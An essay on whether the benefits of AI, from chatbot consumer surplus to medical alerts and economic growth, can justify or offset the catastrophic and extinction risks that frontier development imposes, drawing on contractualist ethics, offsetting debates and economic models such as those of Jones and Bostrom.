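Ordinary independent risks are like a lottery in that the total number of people affected is predictable in a large population. If each of eight billion people had an independent 1% chance of dying, the number of deaths would almost certainly fall within 40,000 of 80 million. With AI extinction, everyone would share a single risk and would die or survive together.

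On the ex ante view, the shared gamble and the lottery impose the same burden, because each person's chance of death is 1% either way. But the risks to a person's family differ. In the shared gamble, a mother in a family of four has a 1% chance of dying along with her whole family. In the lottery, there is almost a 4% chance that at least one of the four dies, but if she were chosen, her children would very probably survive. Somebody who dreads bereavement might prefer the gamble, while somebody who wants to leave descendants might prefer the lottery. Contractualists can count both reasons because they are personal, but the reasons favor different options.

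On the ex post view, the benefits of AI might justify a 1% risk of killing everyone even though they could not justify killing one person in a hundred. This result is stranger, because the view's main attraction is the weight it gives to victims' claims. In the lottery, 80 million people are certain to die, so their deaths count in full and no amount of convenience can justify them. In the shared gamble, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies, so Endörfer's discount for unlikely harms would apply.

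One way to avoid it is to adopt a principle that Steuwer discusses in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. Under this principle, cases with the same expected losses deserve the same treatment if they differ only in how the losses are spread across possible outcomes. The gamble and the lottery would then have to be judged the same way. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that ex post contractualists can't always accept this principle. Suppose you must either point a revolver with one round in its six chambers at someone and pull the trigger once, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The chance of a death is the same. But the person in front of you certainly exists and is owed a justification, whereas the box may be empty, so Zameska thinks you should destroy the box.

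Like the person in front of the gun, everyone now exposed to AI risk already exists, and only the outcome is uncertain. Developers therefore can't use Zameska's argument to treat the claims of living people as hypothetical. But the argument doesn't by itself settle how much a 1% chance of killing them should count. Giving every possible death full weight, however unlikely it is, would make the shared gamble as hard to justify as the lottery, but it would also bring back the problem of paralysis.

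Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* that efforts to reduce catastrophic risk typically generate extremely weak individual claims on both views. But Curran is criticising longtermists, who give great weight to people in the very far future, and is discussing claims to assistance. People exposed to AI risk are asking others not to endanger them, which is usually a stronger kind of claim. A 1% chance of death is also 10,000 times as great as Jeb's chance of injury.

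### Compensation that waits for the harm

The lottery would leave 99 survivors for every victim. They couldn't compensate the dead but could support the bereaved. Paying $100,000 for each death would cost $8 trillion, or about $1,010 per survivor, a heavy burden but perhaps manageable over ten or twenty years. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid, so allowing the risk with compensation for victims would be the same as allowing it without compensation.

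So a developer can't defend the risk of extinction the way an airline defends its flights, by pointing to the benefits now and promising to compensate victims later. On the ex post view, compensation removed the victims' objection to flying, and without it the objection remains, whether at full weight or discounted. On the ex ante view, making the harm less likely or less severe improves people's prospects, but money can't make extinction less severe. Kumar's other condition, due care, therefore matters far more. If a developer could cut the risk from 1% to 0.5% with little burden on anyone, it would have no justification for not doing so.

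The reasoning that gave Jeb a claim to compensation also supports Soares's proposal that developers pay in advance, if they can afford to. The callousness objection is weaker here than it was against Jeb's 50 cents, because nobody is holding back a larger sum that could have helped victims afterwards. But the victims would still be dead, and on the ex post view an advance payment could not make up for that.

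Many catastrophes would fall between the lottery and extinction. One that killed a tenth of humanity, the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, would leave nine survivors for each person who died. But many of them might be hungry or homeless themselves, and a compensation fund invested in AI companies' shares could lose its value just when people needed it.

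## Whether the benefits and the risk come from the same system

People use the word AI both for a hospital program that looks for tumours on scans and for a company's attempt to build superintelligence. If these are parts of one system, the benefit of finding tumours can count against a claim for the risk of trying to build superintelligence. But if the system is only the effort to build ever more capable general models, the hospital program may fall outside it. Its benefits would then be as irrelevant to the claim as those of penicillin.

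Both descriptions are accurate, and each side will tend to choose the one that helps its case. A developer benefits from defining the system broadly enough to include more benefits, while someone demanding compensation would rather define it so narrowly that it includes little except the danger. Hansson's criterion refers to a social system and fair play refers to a scheme, but neither includes a rule for where the system or scheme ends.

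### Three tests

One possible rule is the *same agent* test, which counts a benefit if it came from whoever imposes the risk. This is easy to apply but gives odd results. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps biologists looking for new drugs. It also builds Gemini, a general model at or near the *frontier*, the most capable level any developer has reached. The test would let the company count AlphaFold's benefits against the risk from Gemini. If it sold AlphaFold to a university, the offset would disappear, even though the sale left patients no better or worse off. The baker who sold a customer a loaf and later backed into her car also provided both the benefit and the harm, but that didn't reduce what he owed her.

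The *same causal source* test is whether one act or technology produced both the benefit and the risk. In *Offsetting Risks*, Porat (2016) describes a single negligent choice that increases some risks by 500 and decreases others by 400. As in his work with Posner, he objects that the law counts only the harmful effect. The test works fairly well when the source is a choice. For example, releasing a model that helps both doctors and cybercriminals is one choice with two effects, and training its successor is another choice. The test works badly when the source is a technology, because nearly all modern benefits and dangers share a source if traced back far enough. AlphaFold and chatbots, for instance, both rely on a technique called attention, and both need computer chips and electricity.

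Under the *necessity* test, a benefit counts toward the offset only if it would not exist without the risky work. Applying the test requires evidence about what would otherwise have happened, but it doesn't require drawing a boundary around a technology. The test also needs Porat and Posner's condition that the risky work made the benefit more likely, because otherwise benefits that arose by luck would also count. Necessity seems the best of the three tests, since an offset is supposed to measure how much better off someone is because of the activity that endangers her.

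The test applies to losses as well. If clients would have replaced the translator with ordinary translation software even without a race towards superintelligence, he can't add his lost income to a claim about that race. He may have a separate complaint against the people who sold the software.

### The boater and the toxin

Philosophers have examined a similar problem in the ethics of carbon offsetting. Barry and Cullity (2022), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, ask when someone may pair an act that increases risk with one that reduces it. In their main example, a man's boat trip releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, enough to cause one expected cancer death in the town downstream. While he is out, he runs a machine that extracts 100 units. Barry and Cullity think he may do this, because the townspeople are in no more danger than if he had neither boated nor extracted, a comparison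 they call the *Standard Baseline*.

The extraction has to protect the same people the toxin endangers. *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity's later reply to a critic, describes Greg, who boats on one river and runs his extractor in another. The total amount of toxin is unchanged, but people on the first river are in more danger, and it isn't clear how he could justify that to them by pointing to the extraction in the second. A developer whose cancer program protects patients in rich cities would have the same difficulty justifying the risk to the farmer.

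Barry and Cullity add a *Moralized Baseline* for cases where someone already owes the reduction in risk. Suppose the townspeople pay the man to extract 100 units. He does, then puts 100 units back by going boating. The extraction can't justify the trip, because he already owed it to them. A hospital that buys a tumour-detection service is in a similar position to the townspeople. The developer's contract requires it to provide working scans, so it can't also use those scans to justify the danger from its next model.

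Their *Attributional Baseline* concerns other people's risky acts. In their example, the man pays his neighbour Ned, who intends to go boating, to stay at home, then goes boating himself. The river ends up no dirtier than it would have been, but Barry and Cullity still think the trip is wrong, so they compare the result with a river on which neither man boats. A developer who argues that a less careful rival would otherwise build the same system would likewise get no credit for keeping the rival out, even if it really did so, and would have to justify all of its own risk.

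In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Berkey (2024) accepts the first two baselines but objects to this one. He supposes that the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, that extracting 100 units costs $100, and that Ned will cancel his trip for $50. The man goes boating in every case.

| What the boater does | Cost | Toxin in the river afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts 100 units | $100 | 1,100 units |
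| Pays Ned | $50 | 1,100 units |
| Pays Ned and extracts 50 units | $100 | 1,050 units |

Barry and Cullity's view permits the boater to extract 100 units while Ned goes boating too, but forbids him to pay Ned and extract 50, although this costs him the same and leaves the town safer. Berkey finds that implausible. He proposes instead that the boater must spend at least what it would cost to clean up all of his own toxin, in whatever way leaves people safest. The boater may not just pay Ned $50 and keep the other $50, because Ned's bad intentions shouldn't make it cheaper to endanger people.

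Berkey's rule is unlikely to help AI developers much. He says that if extractors didn't exist, nobody could permissibly go boating, even after paying Ned to stay home. Nobody yet knows how to remove all the catastrophic risk that a frontier model might add, so a developer is more like a boater without an extractor. If researchers found a method that cost $2 billion per model, Berkey's rule would require the developer to spend at least that much. The developer could use part of the money to restrain rivals if that made people safer.

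In *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, Hill thinks even the trip with the extractor is wrong. He imagines a gun with a switch that dissolves bullets other people have fired. Someone shoots recklessly beside a crowd to see how the gun works, and leaves the switch on long enough to save one person for each one killed. The shooting causes no net deaths, but it is plainly wrong, and Hill thinks it matters that the shooter could have tried the gun in an empty place.

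Hill makes the point more simply with three buttons. Button A gives you as much pleasure as a martini. Button B gives you the same pleasure but also adds one expected cancer death to a nearby community. Button C removes one expected death. Pressing B and C together is wrong, because pressing A and C would give you the same pleasure without adding an expected death. If safer tools could draft letters and find tumours, a developer who cites those benefits to defend the race to build frontier AI is like someone who presses B and C. Hill allows people to impose a small risk when avoiding it would take a great sacrifice. His argument is therefore weaker against appeals to benefits that only more advanced AI could bring, though few people would call a risk of human extinction small.

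### From toxins to chatbots

Barry, Cullity and Berkey discuss offsetting one risk by reducing another. They don't ask whether the boater could make up for the toxin by giving the townspeople free concerts, so applying their work to AI benefits such as help with drafting letters or cheaper goods is an inference.

Two of their conditions carry over fairly easily to ordinary benefits. If Greg can't justify endangering one group by protecting another, he presumably can't justify it by entertaining another group either. If a developer gets no credit for scans it owes a hospital, it is hard to see why it should get credit for letter drafting it owes a subscriber. Their reason for permitting the first boat trip doesn't carry over, because the extractor removes the added danger, whereas a chatbot leaves people in just as much danger and gives them something else. On this reasoning, an ordinary benefit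 can at most reduce what the developer owes, and the developer has still imposed a risk.

In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson use broader categories that can include ordinary benefits. Suppose Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot. He might catch it in time, which prevents the harm. If it hits her, he might pay her hospital bills and help around her house, or give money to a charity that helps other people. The user's chatbot most resembles the help around the house, which benefits the person at risk without removing the danger. John and colleagues say that however much Hiroki does for Gemma afterwards, he has still harmed and wronged her.

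John and colleagues also define an offset as something a person does in order to make a harmful act permissible. They think benefits provided without this intention are somewhat less likely to make the act permissible. Companies sell chatbots to make money, so selling them doesn't meet the definition. But John and colleagues are asking whether an act is permissible, so a developer could accept everything they say and still dispute how much it owes.

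### Benefits that don't need the frontier

Some useful AI has little to do with the most powerful models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. The farmer in this discussion has no internet access and could use such a tool. AlphaFold, a more ambitious example, learned from a public database of protein structures and can't write software or carry out a plan. If a program like this helped develop the farmer's vaccine, that benefit probably fails the necessity test, and a company racing towards superintelligence can't count it as an offset.

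The user's chatbot is harder to separate from the race because it is a general model. The best evidence comes from *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index of general performance, while the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A proprietary model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

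If the user lost her subscription tomorrow, she could therefore switch to a model about as good as the best public one of three months earlier. If that model gave her $580 of value a year beyond what she paid, compared with $600 now, the newest frontier work would account for only $20 of her yearly benefit. Soares made a similar point about gains that a safer competitor would have brought a little later. The substitutes can also do paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that took Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion.

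Open-weight developers may keep up partly because frontier companies show them what is possible, so we can't tell from the 93-day gap how good open-weight models would be if nobody had gone first. Open-weight models are also general and powerful, and people can misuse them too. *Data Insights*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts them six to seven months behind frontier models in cyber capabilities. Switching to open-weight models might therefore reduce danger more than usefulness, but the two gaps come from different tests, and skill at hacking is only one source of catastrophic risk.

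Proposals to slow frontier development also suggest that people could keep existing tools without further frontier development. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose restricting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, but exempting outside access to models and narrow kinds of product development and safety work. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and would rather restrict some harmless work than exempt work that speeds up AI progress.

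Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has a related idea in which companies would adopt common limits, based partly on how well a model has learned to predict text, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, sees drawbacks in using text prediction but wants to work on shared measures. A limit on the next model need not take away the one people use now, and a ban on superintelligence could work in the same way.

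### What ties products to the frontier

The most obvious connection is money. Epoch AI reports that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole. The user's $240 subscription contributes a little to this. But the necessity test is whether the product depends on the risky work, and the funding shows only that the risky work depends on the product. If the baker spends his profits on racing his van through the town, his customers pay for the racing, but he could still sell them bread if he stopped.

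The product's price could depend on the race. In a comment on an article about AI prices, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so low prices may partly be a subsidy to users. Suppose it costs $300 a year to serve the user. She pays $240, and investors cover the other $60 because they hope to profit from far more powerful AI. Without that hope, she would pay $300 and her surplus would fall from $600 to $540, so $60 of her benefit would depend on the race.

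*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) provides stronger evidence of a link. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. So frontier models tend to become cheap services within about a year.

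The same discoveries can also make AI more capable. Epoch AI explains that better software lets a developer train a model of a given ability with less computing power, or a more capable model with the same computing power. Suppose a new technique makes training ten times as efficient. A company could build a model like the user's for a tenth of the cost, or spend as much as before and build a more powerful one. The company still decides whether to build the more powerful model, and it could offer the cheaper service without doing so.

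General models connect the two uses even more directly. According to Kaplan, a model first learns from a large amount of text, and a second stage of training teaches it to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful assistant. A single model can therefore explain the user's blood test and write software for its own successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* confirms that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next versions.

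How much this speeds up research is uncertain. METR, which evaluates AI risks, had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration. He puts the share below half, because a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more computing power when they become more productive.

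In the model he uses, the speed of software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles computing power, progress is twice as fast. If a rule holds computing power fixed, doubling effective labour makes progress only about 46% faster. If this is roughly right, governments could slow frontier progress considerably by restricting research computing, while everyone kept using existing models.

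### Benefits already received and the next step

The user's chatbot would probably not exist in its present form if companies hadn't trained a series of frontier models over the past few years. Under the necessity test, a developer can therefore count the chatbot against a claim for the danger those models created, but not against a claim for the danger from its next model, because the user would still have her present chatbot even if the company never built that model.

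Suppose exposure to the past models gave the user a claim worth $400, and she got $600 of value from them. The next model exposes her to a risk worth $1,000 and improves her chatbot by $20. If each step has its own account, she is owed nothing for the past and $980 for the next step. If everything goes into one account, she is owed $1,400 minus $620, or $780. The $200 difference is the part of her past benefits left over after covering the earlier risk.

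Even if a developer always intended to keep going, past benefits don't depend on a risk that nobody has yet taken. The developer might argue for a single account because investors would never have paid for the early models without that plan. This may be true, but it only strengthens the link between past benefits and past risks. A surgeon who cured a patient last year can't deduct the value of the cure from what he owes her for a careless operation this year, even if he had always planned both treatments.

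Separate accounts could also unfairly favor developers. A company might present each new model as adding too little risk for anyone to complain about, even if ten such models together created a serious danger. To prevent this, the risk attributed to each model should include how much it speeds the development of more dangerous later models.

The next model might also bring benefits that no existing tool can, such as a cure for a disease that no other method has cured. Those benefits would pass the necessity test, but they would arrive after people had been exposed to the risk, and a catastrophe could happen first. Barry and Cullity consider a milder form of this problem, since trees planted to offset emissions usually absorb carbon somewhat later than the emissions occur. The delay matters little for carbon. They cite an estimate that a lifetime of emissions without offsetting shortens other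 people's lives by about six months in total, and they calculate that offsetting with an average delay of a year would reduce this to about four hours, because emissions stay in the atmosphere for more than a thousand years.

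## Whether the benefits are large enough

A benefit that depends on the risky work may still be too small to make up for the danger. Comparing the two requires a common unit, and economists usually use money. The *value of a statistical life* is the money people accept for a small added risk of death, divided by that risk. If workers take a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year in return for an extra $1,420, they value a statistical life at $14.2 million. This figure measures how they trade money against small risks, not the price at which any of them would sell their lives.

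The same rate gives a break-even point for benefits:

yearly risk of death covered = yearly value of the benefit ÷ value of a statistical life

For example, if a life is valued at $13 million, a benefit worth $1,200 a year offsets a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 11,000. Someone who faces less risk than that from AI comes out ahead on this measure, but at higher risks the benefit covers only part of her claim.

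US agencies use such values to judge whether safety rules and road improvements are worth their cost. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets out a method for updating the value as prices and real incomes change. The current figure is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012. At that rate, the user's $600 of surplus offsets a yearly risk of death of 42 in a million, or about 1 in 24,000.

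### What users would accept to give up AI

The $600 is an invented figure, but economists have measured what real users gain. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026, asking whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person could accept or refuse a single offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Because different people saw different offers, the researchers could fit a curve showing what share of users would keep their access at each price. The median valuation is the price at which half would accept, and the mean is the area under the curve up to $500.

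People who give up a subscription also stop paying for it. As the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains, respondents account for this saving, so their answers measure consumer surplus rather than the tools' full value.

The mean value per user was $124.50 a month and the median about $11.40, up from $98 and $3.40 the previous July. Across 115 million users, the mean comes to $172 billion a year. By July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab put the total at $183 billion. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the total rose only because more people were using AI.

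The mean is $1,494 a year, which covers a yearly risk of about 1 in 9,500. The median is $137, which covers about 1 in 100,000. The mean is much higher because a minority of users value AI very highly. About 12% of respondents refused even $500, and counting them at $500 each would account for $60 of the monthly mean of $124.50. A distributor that subtracted the mean from everyone's payment would charge the typical user about eleven times what she had gained.

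These figures could be too low, because the $500 cap means we don't know how much the keenest users would want, and giving up AI for a year might be more than twelve times as bad as giving it up for a month. They could be too high, because nobody had to go through with the deal, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out harms such as lost expertise. The question also concerned *all* AI tools. If the newest frontier work accounts for only $20 of the user's yearly benefit, as in the earlier example, that $20 offsets a risk of about 1 in 700,000.

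Most of the value from these tools seems to go to users, which favors the developers. Consumer revenue was only about $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025, excluding sales to businesses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare this with William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept about 3% of the social returns from major technologies in the late twentieth century. But even if companies keep only a small share of the benefits, each person's share may still be small compared with the risk.

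To make that comparison, the table below spreads each risk evenly over the years in question, counting 74 years to 2100. The 2% and 10% figures are the Forecasting Research Institute's expert medians. The rows in which a tenth of humanity dies show the minimum those answers imply.

| Assumed risk | Average yearly chance of death | Yearly benefit needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% by 2100, a tenth of humanity dies | 27 in a million | $380 |
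| 10% by 2100, a tenth of humanity dies | 135 in a million | $1,900 |
| 2% by 2100, everyone dies | 270 in a million | $3,800 |
| 1% within ten years, everyone dies | 1,000 in a million | $14,200 |
| 10% by 2100, everyone dies | 1,350 in a million | $19,000 |

The mean surplus of $1,494 covers only the smallest of these risks, and the median surplus covers none. Even the $450 a month ($5,400 a year) that the institute's experts predicted for the average user would fall well short of the two largest. If most of the danger comes in the next twenty years rather than evenly until 2100, the yearly risk during that time is more than three times the figure in the rows for 2100. So one can argue that chatbots' benefits already cover their users' risk, but only for heavy users or on one of the lower risk estimates.

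### Large risks and poor people

The break-even formula assumes that the compensation people need rises in proportion to the risk, which is reasonable when the risk is tiny. Under this formula, a 1% chance of death would require $142,000, or 95 years of the average user's surplus, and a 50% chance would require $7.1 million. But many people would refuse a 50% chance of death for any amount of money, because they couldn't use the money if they died and each extra million would benefit them less if they lived.

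The model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), can be used to calculate how large a risk of death money could offset. In one version, a person's welfare in a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is her consumption as a multiple of the current US average, and death counts as zero. Jones chose the 7 so that the average American values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, roughly in line with official values. The average American's welfare is now 6, and unlimited wealth could raise it only to 7. She should therefore accept a chance p of immediate death in return for unlimited wealth only if (1 − p) × 7 is greater than 6, so no amount of money could offset a risk of 1 in 7 or more.

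The same model shows why this approach puts a lower monetary value on poor people's lives. Jones puts average US consumption at about $40,000 a year, and the average American values a year of life at $240,000. For someone who consumes half as much, the model gives only $50,000. Money could also compensate that person for a risk of death of up to 2 in 7, twice the limit for the average person. Jones observes that people with little would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards.

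That may be true, but it is a troubling basis for deciding what the farmer is owed. If his willingness to pay implied a value of $284,000, a fiftieth of the US figure, then $30 worth of cheaper seed would cover the same risk for him as $1,494 of chatbot access does for an American. His figure would be low because he badly needs money, not because he minds dying any less. Hayenhjelm's worry about compensating the very poor with food and shelter applies here too.

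One remedy is to use the same value for everyone, as the Department of Transportation does for all Americans. At $14.2 million, the farmer's $30 covers a risk of death of about 2 in a million. Economists sometimes object that a poor country that valued safety at rich-country rates would have too little left for food. This objection is fair when the poor have to pay for their own safety, but it is weak when somebody else endangers them and owes them the money.

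### Lives saved and growth so far

The deaths that medical AI prevents can be compared directly with the deaths that AI might cause, without putting a price on lives. The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials that measure patient outcomes. In a trial in Taiwan, which Lin and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, an AI program read hospital patients' electrocardiograms and alerted doctors to those at high risk of dying. The trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of those in the control group.

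That difference is 7,000 in a million, far more than any yearly risk in the table above, and comes to roughly 55 deaths among the about 8,000 people in the alert group. The estimate is imprecise, since the data are consistent with anything from a 1% to a 30% cut in the death rate. Still, a patient saved by an alert has received a benefit that no chatbot can match. The user and the translator were not in hospital in Taiwan, so they received nothing from the alerts. Reading electrocardiograms doesn't require a frontier model, so even the patients' gains would probably fail the necessity test as an offset against the risks of the race to superintelligence.

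The medical benefits that might reach billions of people are still forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimate that 1.15 million fewer people would die from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. In a world of 9.7 billion people, that is about 119 fewer deaths per million people that year. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe is also eight percentage points higher with rapid progress, which adds at least 108 in a million to the average yearly risk of death. The two figures are close, but the 108 is a minimum and the 119 is a forecast for 2050 alone. The benefit would also go mostly to people in poor countries, where the three diseases cause most of their deaths, while everyone bears the added risk.

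AI has so far produced much less growth than forecasters expect it to produce eventually. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that official statistics on output and productivity do not yet fully reflect AI's effects. Axios (2026) distinguishes how much the building of AI hardware is adding to US growth from how much of a recent surge in US productivity is due to AI. Only the second is clearly a question about benefits, because a data centre adds to measured output during construction whether or not anyone later gains from it, and most of the people exposed to the risk don't own shares in it.

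The total estimated consumer surplus of $183 billion is about 0.6% of a $30 trillion economy. The experts who expect rapid progress to raise annual growth in advanced economies from 2% to 5% by 2050 are predicting a gain several times larger, repeated every year. Economists who think AI's benefits could justify an extinction risk rely on growth at least that fast.

### How much risk growth could justify

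Jones published the final version of his model in 2024. In its simplest form, each year of running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everybody. Continuing to run the AI is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the risk, here 10, is greater than the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. That value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they would lose more by dying and benefit less from extra money.

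How quickly the value of a year of life rises depends on gamma (γ), which measures how fast extra income loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, however rich she already is. That value then reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, as in the example of unlimited wealth, welfare has a ceiling, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the growth rate divided by the risk is only 5, so they should never start.

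Jones also considers a single gamble. People can forgo AI and keep 2% growth and a 1% yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, or they can accept a one-off risk of extinction in return for something better. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| What AI brings if it goes well | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
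| Unlimited income at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited income and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, unlimited income is worth only slightly more risk than 10% growth, because people soon come close to the ceiling. The 7.1% is half of the 1 in 7 calculated above, since people would also have become richer without AI. Halving the death rate is worth much more risk, because a longer life doesn't lose value the way extra income does, and it is the same kind of gain as the loss people are risking. If this is right, a developer who wants to justify a serious risk of extinction should talk about cures and much less about growth.

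At each of these limits, the average person's prospects are equally good with or without AI, so the limits are a kind of break-even point for large risks, judged before the outcome is known. But they depend on averages and on a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, so they don't show that AI would leave the farmer or the translator as well off. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and acknowledges that many people would disagree.

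Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make a similar comparison and reach a far stricter result. They assume growth of 1.75% a year without transformative AI and 30% with it, and discount future welfare by 3% a year. Under these assumptions, transformative AI is worth developing only if the immediate risk of extinction is below about 1 in 100,000 when γ is 2, or below 45% when γ is 1.

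The 1 in 100,000 seems to depend mainly on how the model values being alive. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a bare minimum, and treat life at that minimum as no better than death. Their results fit a starting point of about 47,000 times the minimum:

0.03 ÷ 47,000 × (1 ÷ 0.0475 − 1 ÷ 0.33) ≈ 0.0000115

At that starting point, people already have 99.998% of the welfare that unlimited income could bring, so extra income from AI could add almost nothing. A year of life is also worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If people instead start at seven times the minimum, which gives Jones's value of six, the same comparison limits the risk that growth could justify to about 8%. Jones's limit of a few per cent therefore seems more reasonable than 1 in 100,000 if growth is the only benefit, though many experts estimate the actual risk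 to be higher.

### What safety would be worth

Even if AI is worth some risk, it doesn't follow that people should accept a risk that money could reduce. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He counts only the welfare of people already alive. He starts by assuming a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years and valuing a statistical life at $10 million. He also assumes that spending could remove half of the extinction risk, and that spending a whole year's economic output would eliminate half of that removable portion.

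On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would cut the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. Jones defends the high figure by pointing out that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 the average American produces in a year. He adds that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

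Nobody knows how effective such spending would be, so Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best share of output to spend averaged 8.1%. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending did too little to reduce it. For example, spending nothing would be best if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1% and the other starting assumptions stayed the same.

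For an average American, 8.1% of output is about $6,900 a year, more than four times the mean consumer surplus. This is what a society acting in its members' own interests might spend on lowering the risk, not what a developer owes her. It suggests that even users who gain a lot from AI would gain more from a safer version. Growiec and Prettner get still higher figures. With γ at 1, which makes people more tolerant of risk, they estimate that people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because it comes out of the much larger consumption that rapid growth would bring, but the estimate still means that most of AI's promised wealth would be worth giving up to remove the danger.

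### Risky surgery

Bostrom, who in 2020 imagined the girl in Azerbaijan, has since made the strongest case that superintelligence could be worth an enormous risk to people now alive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. The patient might die during the operation, but without it the disease will kill him. Everyone now alive is likewise on course to die, and about 170,000 people do so every day.

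His simplest calculation assumes people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could rejuvenate people so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

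Most of Bostrom's paper is about timing. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, his basic formula gives a best delay of about eight months, or a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he favors moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before releasing it widely. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

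The 97% limit depends heavily on treating all years of life as equally valuable. Bostrom also considers discounting future years by 3% a year, which lowers the limit to about 44% in the simple choice between launching now and never launching. He also allows for extra years having diminishing value, and notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. The 97% also depends on the assumption that nothing else will greatly extend people's lives. Bostrom agrees that it could make sense to wait much longer if ordinary medicine were about to do so.

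The calculation also favors some people over others. An old or very ill person may not live to see a later launch, and someone whose life is miserable has less to lose. A healthy young person has time to wait for the risk to fall. If the user is 30 and her grandmother is 85, the same launch date could be too early for the user and too late for her grandmother, so adding up their expected years of life doesn't show that both have been treated fairly. The farmer would gain only if the treatment reached his village, and the average is calculated as if it would.

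In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts the well-being of people alive today but mostly ignores what they want. Häggström argues that many of them care whether humanity continues after they die, and that few would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their children and parents, but thinks its effects on timing might roughly cancel out. Concern for future generations is different, because it can give a living person a reason to object even if only the living have claims.

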